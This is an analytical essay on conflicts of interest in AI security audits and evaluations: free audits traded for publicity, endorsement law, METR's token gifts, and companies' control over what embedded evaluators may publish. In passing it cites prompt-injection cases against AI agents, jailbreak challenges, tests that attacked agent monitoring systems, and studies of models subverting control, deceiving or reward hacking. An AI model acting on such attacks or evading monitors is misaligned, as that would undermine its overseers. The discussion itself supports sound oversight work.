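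Publicity can benefit the client as well. The security firm Hacken offers companies a "Secured by Hacken" badge for AI products it has audited, and lists shorter sales cycles among the benefits. Shipped With Bugs' *The vibe-coded SaaS security audit* is a solo tester's offer to examine online software that its owners built largely with AI. The Hacker News founders wanted a case study as their payment, but this tester's price list includes an optional co-authored write-up as a $1,000 benefit to the client. When the auditor and the client both gain from a flattering account, neither has much reason to insist on publishing the unflattering findings.

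Sometimes the audited company proposes the exchange. In its *Design partner programme*, the software vendor Aperintel asks outsiders to spend six to ten unpaid hours over three weeks attacking one of its products. In return, they get early access to the product and a named acknowledgement in a research paper. Aperintel sets the scope and publishes the redacted results for future paying customers to rely on. Those customers should know that the testers worked for credit and that the vendor chose what they attacked.

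### How a free audit becomes a contingent fee

Suppose a case study would bring the security firm $60,000 in new business, and the software company would agree to one 90% of the time after a clean report but only 20% of the time after a bad one. The firm can then expect publicity worth $54,000 from a clean report and $12,000 from a bad one. The clean report is worth $42,000 more to the firm, which is more than the full fee a paying client would have owed.

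The firm's expected income depends on what it finds, even though the contract includes no bonus for a favorable result. In effect, it is working for a contingent fee, which accountants may not charge for an audit. If the testers' time costs the firm $25,000, it makes $29,000 on average by passing the agent and loses $13,000 by failing it. An established firm can absorb that loss, but two founders with no revenue and investors to impress may struggle to. The case study may also be worth far more to them. If it is worth $300,000 and the chances of consent are the same, passing the agent is worth $210,000 more than failing it.

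Whether an auditor profits from understating a flaw also depends on the risk of getting caught. In the earlier example, an auditor who calls a critical flaw moderate has a 6% chance of losing $500,000, so the expected penalty is $30,000, which is less than the $42,000 gain.

The gap comes from letting the software company decide after the audit whether to allow a case study. Under those terms, a clean result would be worth $42,000 more to the firm whether the company paid nothing, half or all of the $40,000 fee. The gap is more dangerous when the audit is free because publicity is then all the firm earns.

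If the software company agrees in writing before testing to allow a case study whatever the result, the audit firm can expect $60,000 either way, so the publicity gives it no incentive to favor one result. The only drawback is that the software company can't change its mind later.

However, the calculation assumes that readers find bad and clean results equally interesting. "We sent 4,000 hostile e-mails and nothing happened" is a duller headline than "One invisible sentence made a booking agent refund a stranger", which could bring in clients for years. Security firms do publish such stories about named products. Trail of Bits, for example, described an audit in which it found four prompt-injection techniques that could steal private Gmail data through the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The table shows what happens if a case study about a bad result is worth $80,000 and one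 about a clean result $30,000.

| Value of the case study | When the client decides | Expected value of a clean result | Expected value of a bad result | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 either way | After the report | $54,000 | $12,000 | $42,000 for a clean result |
| $60,000 either way | Before testing | $60,000 | $60,000 | None |
| $30,000 if clean, $80,000 if bad | After the report | $27,000 | $16,000 | $11,000 for a clean result |
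| $30,000 if clean, $80,000 if bad | Before testing | $30,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 for a bad result |

With the second pair of values, advance consent gives the testers a strong incentive to write an alarming report instead of a mild incentive to write a clean one. The hotel chain might still prefer that, since a missed flaw could cost it more than an exaggerated one. The software company, however, could lose a sale over an attack that rarely works.

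The firm has less room to dramatize the findings if the case study has to state how many of the hostile e-mails produced refunds, how often they did so, and the largest refund the agent could issue. It also helps if somebody with no part in the firm's marketing settles the severity ratings before anyone starts writing the case study.

Shipped With Bugs openly ties its pay to finding serious flaws. The client pays half the price in advance and gets it back if the tester finds no flaw rated High or Critical under CVSS, a widely used severity scale. On the cheapest package, $1,500 can therefore depend on whether the tester scores a single flaw as High or Medium. The tester reports finding at least one High or Critical flaw in every audit of this kind so far. That is plausible for software built in a hurry, but the result would look the same if the guarantee led the tester to score borderline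 flaws too high. These terms may suit a client who only wants to find and fix problems, and who can check each finding using the steps in the report. They are less suitable if the client's own customers will read the report.

### Free or cheap work with other motives

Pro bono auditors work free for clients who can't pay. Cornell Tech's *SETS AI Content Red Team Clinic* does this for public service organisations. Graduate students make several hundred attempts, mostly by writing prompts, to get harmful or unexpected output from a client's public-facing AI tool, and then write a report with recommendations. The clinic does no penetration testing. Students gain experience and the university gains goodwill whether or not the tool passes. The clinic also doesn't certify that the tool is safe, so the client has less to gain from pressuring the students for a favourable report.

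In a third-party-funded audit, someone other than the software company or the auditor pays, such as the hotel chain, an insurer, or a charity that supports open-source software. The software company gets a free audit and the auditor still earns its normal fee, so the auditor doesn't need to recover its costs through publicity. The funder's motives matter, however, because a hotel chain choosing between two vendors wants an accurate report, whereas an investor about to sell shares in one of them would prefer a flattering one.

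An introductory discount is an ordinary sales tactic. Cobalt's *Innovating with AI?* (2025) offered 40% off a penetration test of AI applications if the test was bought between 27 October and 31 December. The terms cover matters such as when the test must take place, but not publicity. Zealynx's *AI Security Audits* advertises $2,400 of senior auditors' time for $500. The auditor gives up a known sum in the hope of later work. This brings back the repeat-business problem but adds no reward for a flattering case study. Zealynx also admits that its AI work is newer than its other work and mostly covered by confidentiality agreements, so an auditor in that position could have very little to show new clients even after years of excellent work.

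Some free tests are closer to sales samples. The *Free AI security assessment* from 0DIN, which is backed by Mozilla, covers one AI agent "with no cost and no commitment". Pillar Security's *Securing Your AI Transformation* promises a free red-team assessment to companies that fill in a contact form. Neither offer mentions publicity. The security firm gets a chance to sell the company something later, and a company whose agent withstands every attack has less reason to buy. Free samples are therefore more likely to exaggerate flaws than to hide them. 0DIN gives the client the exact request behind each finding, so the client's engineers can test it themselves.

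Other testers examine systems without being asked. SRLabs describes one such test, of a company's publicly reachable AI assistant, on the page where it sells AI security services. The operator had left a debugging mode on, and the testers used it to obtain administrators' credentials and then the identity tokens the assistant held, without attacking the model. SRLabs told the operator and waited for a fix before publishing. It also notes, as few firms do in their advertising, that one case shows that such a path exists, but not how common such paths are.

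Unsolicited tests don't require a client's consent. But the testers choose the targets and decide whether to publish, and they seldom write blog posts about tests that find nothing. Anyone who judged AI security by these posts would overestimate how often systems fail.

### What a famous client's praise is worth

HackerOne, which recruits outside hackers to look for flaws in its clients' systems, uses Anthropic's name to promote its services. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming* quotes Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and its Safeguards Research Team, and a HackerOne sales brief quotes the team again. Neither document mentions a discount or a free service, and the quotes don't show that there was one, since clients may praise a supplier because they are satisfied with its work.

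The team's quotation is about a challenge in which outsiders spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get past the safeguards on an Anthropic system. On the product page, the team reports "zero universal jailbreaks" and adds that the exercise showed where its safeguards needed refining. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole range of forbidden requests. In the sales brief, the quotation includes the number of participants, 339, but no result. A buyer who cares about the result should look it up in Anthropic's technical account of the challenge, because a testimonial like this advertises the client's product as well as the auditor's.

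Testimonials are weak evidence even when the client paid full price, because the auditor chooses which ones to publish. A firm with fifty clients can fill a web page with praise from the only five who were delighted and leave out the other forty-five.

### Free model access at METR

In AI, audited companies also give valuable gifts to their auditors. METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no funding from AI companies but accepts access to their models. It acknowledges using "significant free tokens" and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided access and tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge customers by the number they use.

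A theft gave outsiders some idea of the value of the free credits a developer had granted METR. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of these credits over three weeks. That figure covers only what the attacker used, so it does not show how much METR receives in a year. METR gave several reasons for not noticing sooner. One was that it wasn't paying for the tokens, so its spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time it had no way to limit that kind of key.

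An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and charging METR for access would only reduce testing. Free tokens for an evaluation are rather like a safety inspector's free entry to a factory, which nobody regards as a bribe. But METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering. That is much closer to receiving a grant, because METR would otherwise have to pay for those tokens with donations. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, listed free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provide it for research even when METR isn't evaluating their models.

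None of this shows that METR has softened a report. Five companies have given it access, so it does not depend on any one of them for all its tokens, and its donors could probably cover $600,000 worth of credits. A small evaluator that lost its free credits might have to shut down a project. Money alone would not get METR access to a model that its developer hasn't released.

METR has already become stricter about donations. Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now refuses donations from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. It could be stricter about the tokens too, by publishing the value it receives from each company every year, split between evaluations and other uses.

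### Whether small gifts change behaviour

The best-known evidence on small gifts comes from medicine. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) compared records of drug companies' payments to American doctors with the doctors' prescriptions. Most of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted even one meal promoting a brand-name drug prescribed that drug more often, relative to its alternatives, than doctors who had accepted none.

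The study found an association between meals and prescribing but could not establish that the meals caused it. Sales representatives may buy lunch for doctors who already like the drug, and some doctors may learn something useful during the meal. The study also measured prescriptions, which are very different from an auditor's judgement about whether a flaw is critical or moderate.

In AI audits, it matters who receives the gift. When an auditor works for free in exchange for publicity, the client receives it, so gratitude is more likely to make the client's testimonial kinder than to soften the auditor's findings. A head of security who has received $40,000 of free work may feel it would be rude to mention that the testers were slow. Free tokens are a gift to the auditor, like the meals given to doctors, so they could soften the findings, although tokens for a research organisation are a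 less personal benefit than a meal.

A gift may bias an evaluator who feels no gratitude. US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff point out that people who review free products may fear that the company will stop sending them if the reviews are negative, whatever the company tells them. An evaluator with free tokens could have the same worry. The medical evidence is a good reason to disclose small gifts, but nobody can use it to calculate how much a given gift would bias an AI audit.

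### When American law requires disclosure

The US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides (FTC, 2025) describe a material connection as a tie between an advertiser and an endorser that might affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. Free or discounted products can count even if the advertiser asks for nothing in return, and so can early access or a chance to appear in a promotion. The advertiser or endorser must disclose the tie clearly if a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about it or expect it. FTC staff explain that the Guides do not have the force of law, but that the agency can use section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, to take action against companies that depart from them.

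If the software company's head of security praises the security firm on the firm's website, the firm is the advertiser and the head of security is the endorser. The free audit, worth $40,000, gives the endorser a reason to be favorable, so under the Guides' general principle the firm should disclose it. The disclosure can be short. FTC staff accept "Thanks XYZ for the free product" if the endorser received nothing else, but they reject a bare thank-you, the word "gifted" alone, and a disclosure that readers can see only by clicking a link. A note beside the quotation saying that the firm tested the agent free of charge would probably be enough.

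The need for disclosure can also depend on when the endorser learns of the reward. In one example in the Guides, a restaurant puts up a sign telling diners that they may appear in a television advertisement. Diners who see it might praise the new burger to get on television, so the advertisement has to disclose that they knew. If the restaurant tells them only after they have given their opinions, no disclosure is needed, even if it then pays to use their comments. By the same reasoning, a client that paid full price and praised its auditor without expecting a reward could later accept a discount without any need to disclose it.

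When the software company tells hotel chains that an outside firm has tested its agent, the endorser is now the security firm. The FTC gives two relevant examples with different outcomes. In one, a paper manufacturer pays a non-profit a reasonable fee to evaluate its product, then prints the non-profit's seal on the packaging. The manufacturer needn't disclose the fee, because buyers expect companies to pay for certification. In the other, an internet provider that calls itself the fastest, based on tests it commissioned and paid for, should disclose its relationship with the tester.

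Most hotel chains probably expect a software company to pay for its own audit, but fewer will guess that the auditor worked for free in the hope of using the job in its marketing. A free audit may therefore need a disclosure where a paid one does not.

Some arrangements are deceptive even when disclosed. The FTC describes a website that ranks headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher places. Disclosing the payments would not help, because they determine the ranking. Similarly, if a security firm lowered a severity rating to get a case study from a client, the rating would still be misleading even if the report disclosed the case study.

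The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) is tougher than the Guides, because courts can impose civil penalties on companies that knowingly break it, but it covers less of this market. It bans companies from paying for consumer reviews on condition that they express a particular sentiment, though companies may offer incentives for honest reviews. FTC staff say the rule's definitions of consumer and celebrity testimonials exclude endorsements by businesses. A software company's praise for its auditor would therefore fall outside those provisions.

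One provision does cover endorsements by organisations, and it bars a company from presenting an organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions about its products. FTC staff give the example of a company that invents a seal and awards it to itself. A software company that described a red-team firm as independent while secretly owning it could also violate the provision.

How the Guides apply to business-to-business marketing is less clear. They recognise organisations as endorsers, but they define a material connection by what the audience expects, and their examples involve consumer purchases such as burgers, laser eye surgery and coffee makers. A hotel chain's security buyer is a professional who can ask questions before signing. The exchange needs no disclosure if nearly all such buyers know that young security firms trade audits for case studies, but it does if a significant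 minority don't. FTC staff concede that they sometimes lack information about what an audience understands, and this audience is specialised.

It is also unclear whether a quotation from a named employee, such as the head of security, is the company's endorsement or the employee's own. A famous founder might count as a celebrity, since FTC staff include people known for their success in business in that category. A disclosure takes one sentence, so a firm would be foolish to omit it and wait for the FTC to settle these questions.

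### Terms that make a free audit defensible

A start-up with three employees may go without an audit if it cannot get a free one. SecureLayer7's *AI / LLM security assessment* advertises a heavily discounted penetration test for companies that have not yet raised their first large investment round and need to pass a big customer's security checks. Tests like this can find flaws that would otherwise reach customers. Buyers also benefit from new auditors, because the pool of AI auditors would stay as small as it is now if only firms with well-known clients could win work.

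A free audit does the least harm when nobody outside the company relies on it. If the software company only wants to repair its agent, a tester who wants a good story will look hard for flaws, and the engineers can check each one themselves. The risk to others begins when the company gives the report to the hotel chain. A cautious start-up could use the free audit for repairs and later pay for the one it shows to customers.

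If the client does intend to show customers the free audit, it should agree before testing that the firm may publish any result after a fixed period for repairs. Shipped With Bugs normally waits 90 days after the fix. The client can keep the right to correct errors and remove secrets, but not to block the whole text. If it doesn't want its name next to a critical flaw, it can choose anonymity in advance, as aiagentlover proposed. An anonymous case study might be worth only $20,000 to the firm, but it poses less risk to the client. If the client consents to publication 95% of the time after a clean result and 85% after a bad one, the case study's expected value to the firm is just $2,000 lower after a bad result. Letting the client choose between its name and anonymity after reading the report would bring back the larger gap.

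An audit firm should ask a client for a testimonial only after the final report, because nobody can honestly promise to praise work that hasn't happened yet. Neither the retest nor the price of the next job must depend on the client's answer.

The contract also needs to guarantee the amount of work. When a paying client needs the auditor's time, the free audit is the obvious one to cut short or hand to a junior tester. Audits can also suffer when nobody pays for proper measurements, as they did in Gujarat. The software company should get as many testing days as $40,000 would have bought, and both the contract and the report should state that number.

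The report and the case study can then both include a statement such as "The firm tested this agent free of charge in return for the right to publish a case study. The company agreed to publication before the tests began." The hotel chain would know what the firm stood to gain, and that the software company could not have withheld a bad result.

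## Control over access, scope and publication

A developer can influence an auditor without paying it. METR takes no fees from the companies that build the most advanced models, but it can study an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. The developer also decides what METR can see, how long the access lasts and whether to grant it again.

### Influence without payment

Even if the security firm in the hotel example tests the booking agent for free and wants nothing in return, not even a case study, the software company still sets the terms of the test. It can exclude attachments or supply the version of the agent from before a risky update. It can also withhold the agent's hidden instructions and logs, so the testers spend days guessing at things an employee could look up in a minute.

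The length of the test also matters. Three of the firm's forty hostile e-mails produced refunds. If the testers had only had time to try ten of the forty, chosen at random, there would have been a 41% chance of missing all three, in which case an honest report would have made the agent look safe. The company can also choose when the test takes place. A serious finding a week before launch may delay the launch, but a week after launch it can only lead to a patch.

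The company may ask an employee to sit with the testers to answer questions and make sure that no customer data leaves the building. But an engineer who would privately admit a problem, such as logs that nobody has been reading, is less likely to do so in front of a colleague from the legal department. The company also learns of the findings early and has more time to prepare its objections.

Most of these limits can have innocent explanations, such as protecting customers' privacy or limited staff time, so a narrow scope does not prove that a company is hiding something.

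A company that decides whether to invite the auditor back has leverage over the auditor's findings. In the earlier formula for when an auditor gains by shading a report, V was the value of future business. For METR, V is the value of future access, which donors' money cannot replace. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is correct, but revoking it would hurt Anthropic. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a harsh report, METR could tell the press, and customers would wonder what METR had found.

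### Redaction and editorial control

Companies that give external auditors access to their systems usually want to see the report before publication. A redaction right lets the company remove confidential details, while editorial control lets it decide what the report says. For example, a company might redact the exact sentence that made its AI system issue improper refunds, because criminals could copy it. Changing the finding's severity from "critical" to "moderate" would be editorial control.

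Some details are harder to classify. Suppose the firm rated the flaw critical because the agent can refund up to $5,000 without a person's approval. The software company wants to keep the limit secret because thieves could use it. If it removes the figure, the hotel chain sees a severe rating without an explanation, and the company's salespeople can suggest that the testers exaggerated. The firm could instead write that the agent can refund more than the price of a week's stay without approval. This would let the hotel chain judge the rating without revealing the exact limit to thieves.

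An approval right also lets the company suppress a detail by not responding to the auditor, because the auditor can publish only what the company has approved. Under a redaction right, the auditor can publish whatever the company does not remove.

According to METR, companies could approve which non-public evidence went into its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, but had no editorial control. The public report dealt with the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR examined what harm the agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. It then wrote a private report for each company.

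Under these terms, a company could stop METR from publishing a damaging fact, but it could not make METR call a risk low. METR knew what each company had withheld from publication and could account for it when wording its conclusions. Readers couldn't see that information, so they had to trust METR's judgement wherever evidence was missing.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

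Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the talks covered having company employees observe the evaluators, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises two sources' account that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position, but only one of the sources said so. Stan mentions no similar change at OpenAI.

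Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that returning evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. New firms need its approval for their reports while they are getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

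OpenAI was describing a right to redact. Anthropic's terms for new firms go further. Anthropic must sign off their reports, so it can also refuse to, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. New evaluators may well misread their results, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on drafts. The rule also most tightly controls the firms with the shortest record in this work, which probably have the greatest need to be invited back. Stan's summary does not name the new firms, so it is unclear whether they include Accenture.

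### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can require redactions without being able to block a report.

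Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. OpenAI's protocols for them cover scope, a secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

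The assignments are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. It will look for this in training, evaluations and OpenAI's own use of its models, and will examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the task's designers wanted).

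Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Six weeks may be long enough to review a set of tests, but it is probably too short to learn how a company treats bad results when a launch is close.

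However, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This makes a narrow scope much less misleading. If the security firm in the hotel example had the same right, it could tell the hotel chain that the software company had excluded attachments from the test.

### A trade secret that is also evidence of risk

Evaluators and companies have the most to argue about when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. One example is how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Competitors would like to know which methods are working. The public also has an interest, because faster progress than expected leaves less time to notice that models have become dangerous.

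Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study METR carried out inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

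METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what was withheld from readers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been redacted.

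Anthropic's right to redact non-public information was not editorial control, because Anthropic did not dictate METR's conclusions. But most of what an evaluator with deep access learns is non-public. A right to redact all of it is far broader than a right to remove a customer's name, and it can leave the public unable to check the evaluator's conclusions.

The published evidence leaves considerable doubt. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The redacted evidence might help readers choose between these figures, but METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

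METR's access was still useful to outsiders. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

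The public wording was defensible but more reassuring than the private version. Nobody outside the company could have known this without an evaluator who had read both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

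Anthropic could reduce the need for trust by showing the redacted evidence to another evaluator, under the same confidentiality rules, and letting that evaluator announce whether it agreed with METR. Competitors would learn almost nothing from the announcement.

### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's proposal, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, although their employers stood to gain from this kind of work.

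The first item on the list is independence, which means that an evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate its conflicts of interest. No developer of the most advanced models should own it, govern it or do other significant business with it, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Accenture sells services built on Claude, so it would have difficulty meeting the restriction on other business. Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports conflicts with the requirement of full editorial control.

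The signatories also want each developer to use several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have each engaged more than one evaluator. The assignments at OpenAI overlap slightly, since both Apollo and Transluce will consider how well evaluations bring out bad behaviour.

The third condition is transparency about methods, findings, access and the terms of the work. Developers should limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak promptly and directly to the board. Developers may redact findings and evidence only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. This is narrower than Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information. Yet Anthropic could defend many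 of its November redactions as protecting intellectual property, and the letter does not specify who decides which interests are critical. Access to the board would help, because directors could read evidence withheld from the public.

Under the fourth condition, a developer may not retaliate against an evaluator for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. The signatories ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after a bad report. It is harder to prevent a developer from quietly declining to renew, since it can always say its priorities have changed. A multi-year commitment like the kind that protects paid auditors would help.

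Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This covers systems, data, tools and offices, as well as candid one-to-one conversations with staff, which would be impossible with a company observer present. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to come closer to this condition than OpenAI's pilots.

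### How much a critical report proves

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

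METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review. It therefore published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and advised readers to use the original. Readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. The security firm in the hotel example could likewise publish the final report together with the draft that called the flaw critical.

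The review came out on 8 May. Three months later METR began its eleven-week study at Anthropic, and in October Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR's team. METR's *Updates* page also lists two exercises in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor less than four weeks after METR published the October findings. METR has not lost access over criticism of this kind, which is good evidence that developers tolerate more than praise.

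However, the companies had relatively little to lose from this criticism, because METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion, and engineers can patch a monitoring system. Nobody knows what would happen if METR announced that a flagship model was too dangerous to release. The public also can't see findings that an evaluator softened or decided not to pursue.

One critical report may be only weak evidence that an evaluator is independent. Suppose an independent evaluator publishes a critical finding in 60% of its reviews and a compromised one does so in 20%. A reader who starts with even odds should put the chance of independence at 75% after seeing one such finding. But a compromised evaluator has a reason to publish mild criticism, because it makes later praise more believable. If it does so in 50% of its reviews, the same finding raises the chance of independence to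 only about 55%.

A critical report does not change how an evaluator's ties look from outside. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR's review of the February report suggests independence in fact on that occasion, but an informed outsider could still object to the ties.

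An evaluator that has seen the full text of a company's report can also judge the redactions. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions to an earlier risk report justified on balance, and METR (2026) assessed another set against four criteria. Reviewing redactions does not cover information that the company left out of the report entirely. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not rule on whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of the February report.

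### Weighing secrecy against scrutiny

The companies have good reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator that works inside several competing developers is an attractive target for thieves, and METR (2026) describes two near-misses. One was the theft of its key in March. In the other, in May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. Secrecy can also help safety, since a leaked training method could help less careful developers build dangerous models sooner.

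But control over publication does little to prevent the leak that the companies reportedly fear most, because an evaluator who wants to pass a secret to a competitor will not put it in a public report. Background checks, cooling-off periods and limits on who sees what address that risk better. METR (2026) describes using mock questioning to help new staff practise responding to sensitive questions. It also labels its documents and channels with six levels of confidentiality, and lets only the researchers on a model's evaluation see what the model writes. A redaction right adds protection against accidental disclosure, but none of these concerns justifies letting a company sign off an evaluator's conclusions.

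A ban on working at two companies at once could reduce independence if it applied to whole organisations. METR, which now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would have to choose one and would then depend on that company for all its embedded work. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could keep two separate teams.

Companies that decide alone what to redact will tend to redact too much, because a leak would harm them directly, while an uninformative report mostly harms customers and the public. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the overlap between intellectual property and evidence of risk can lead to arguments and redactions. An arbitrator whom both sides trusted with the secrets could settle these arguments. The company would have to explain why each detail was dangerous to publish, and the evaluator why readers needed it.

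Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because METR lacks a regulator's authority. The difference also affects redaction. American bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but their agencies can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR cannot give Anthropic orders, so its influence depends largely on what it can tell the public.

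## What auditors should disclose and what disclosure achieves

Disclosure means telling readers about a tie that could influence an auditor's judgement, but it doesn't remove the tie. If the lead tester in the hotel example owns shares in the software company and the report mentions them, the hotel chain is better informed, but the tester still makes money when the agent sells well.

Other remedies go further than disclosure. Recusal means the tester steps aside from the affected work, for instance by leaving the severity ratings to a colleague. A prohibition bars anyone who owns shares in the audited company from working on the audit. Mitigation is a looser term for anything that weakens a tie's influence, such as having a second firm repeat some of the tests.

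*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could work inside AI companies, suggests that contracts could require evaluators to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. It argues that disclosure can make sources of bias "more visible and easier to manage". The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to mitigate their conflicts as well as disclose them, because disclosed conflicts still have to be managed.

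### What a full statement covers

An auditor's disclosure statement should begin with what the audited company paid, even if it paid nothing. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biosecurity risks, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses the funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. If a report doesn't mention a fee, readers can't tell whether the auditor worked for free or omitted the fee.

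Auditors should disclose payments in kind alongside the fee, with an estimated value, because "the company supplied free tokens" could mean $500 or $600,000. They should also disclose how much they earn from other business tied to the company, such as what Accenture earns from selling services built on Claude.

The auditor or its staff may own shares in the audited company, and the audited company or a rival may own part of the auditor, as with Anthropic's investment in Goodfire.

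Staff ties are harder to list, because people in a small field tend to know one another. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The Forum's letter lists him as a co-founder of AIUC. These ties are public and need not bias anyone, but readers shouldn't have to search staff biographies to find them.

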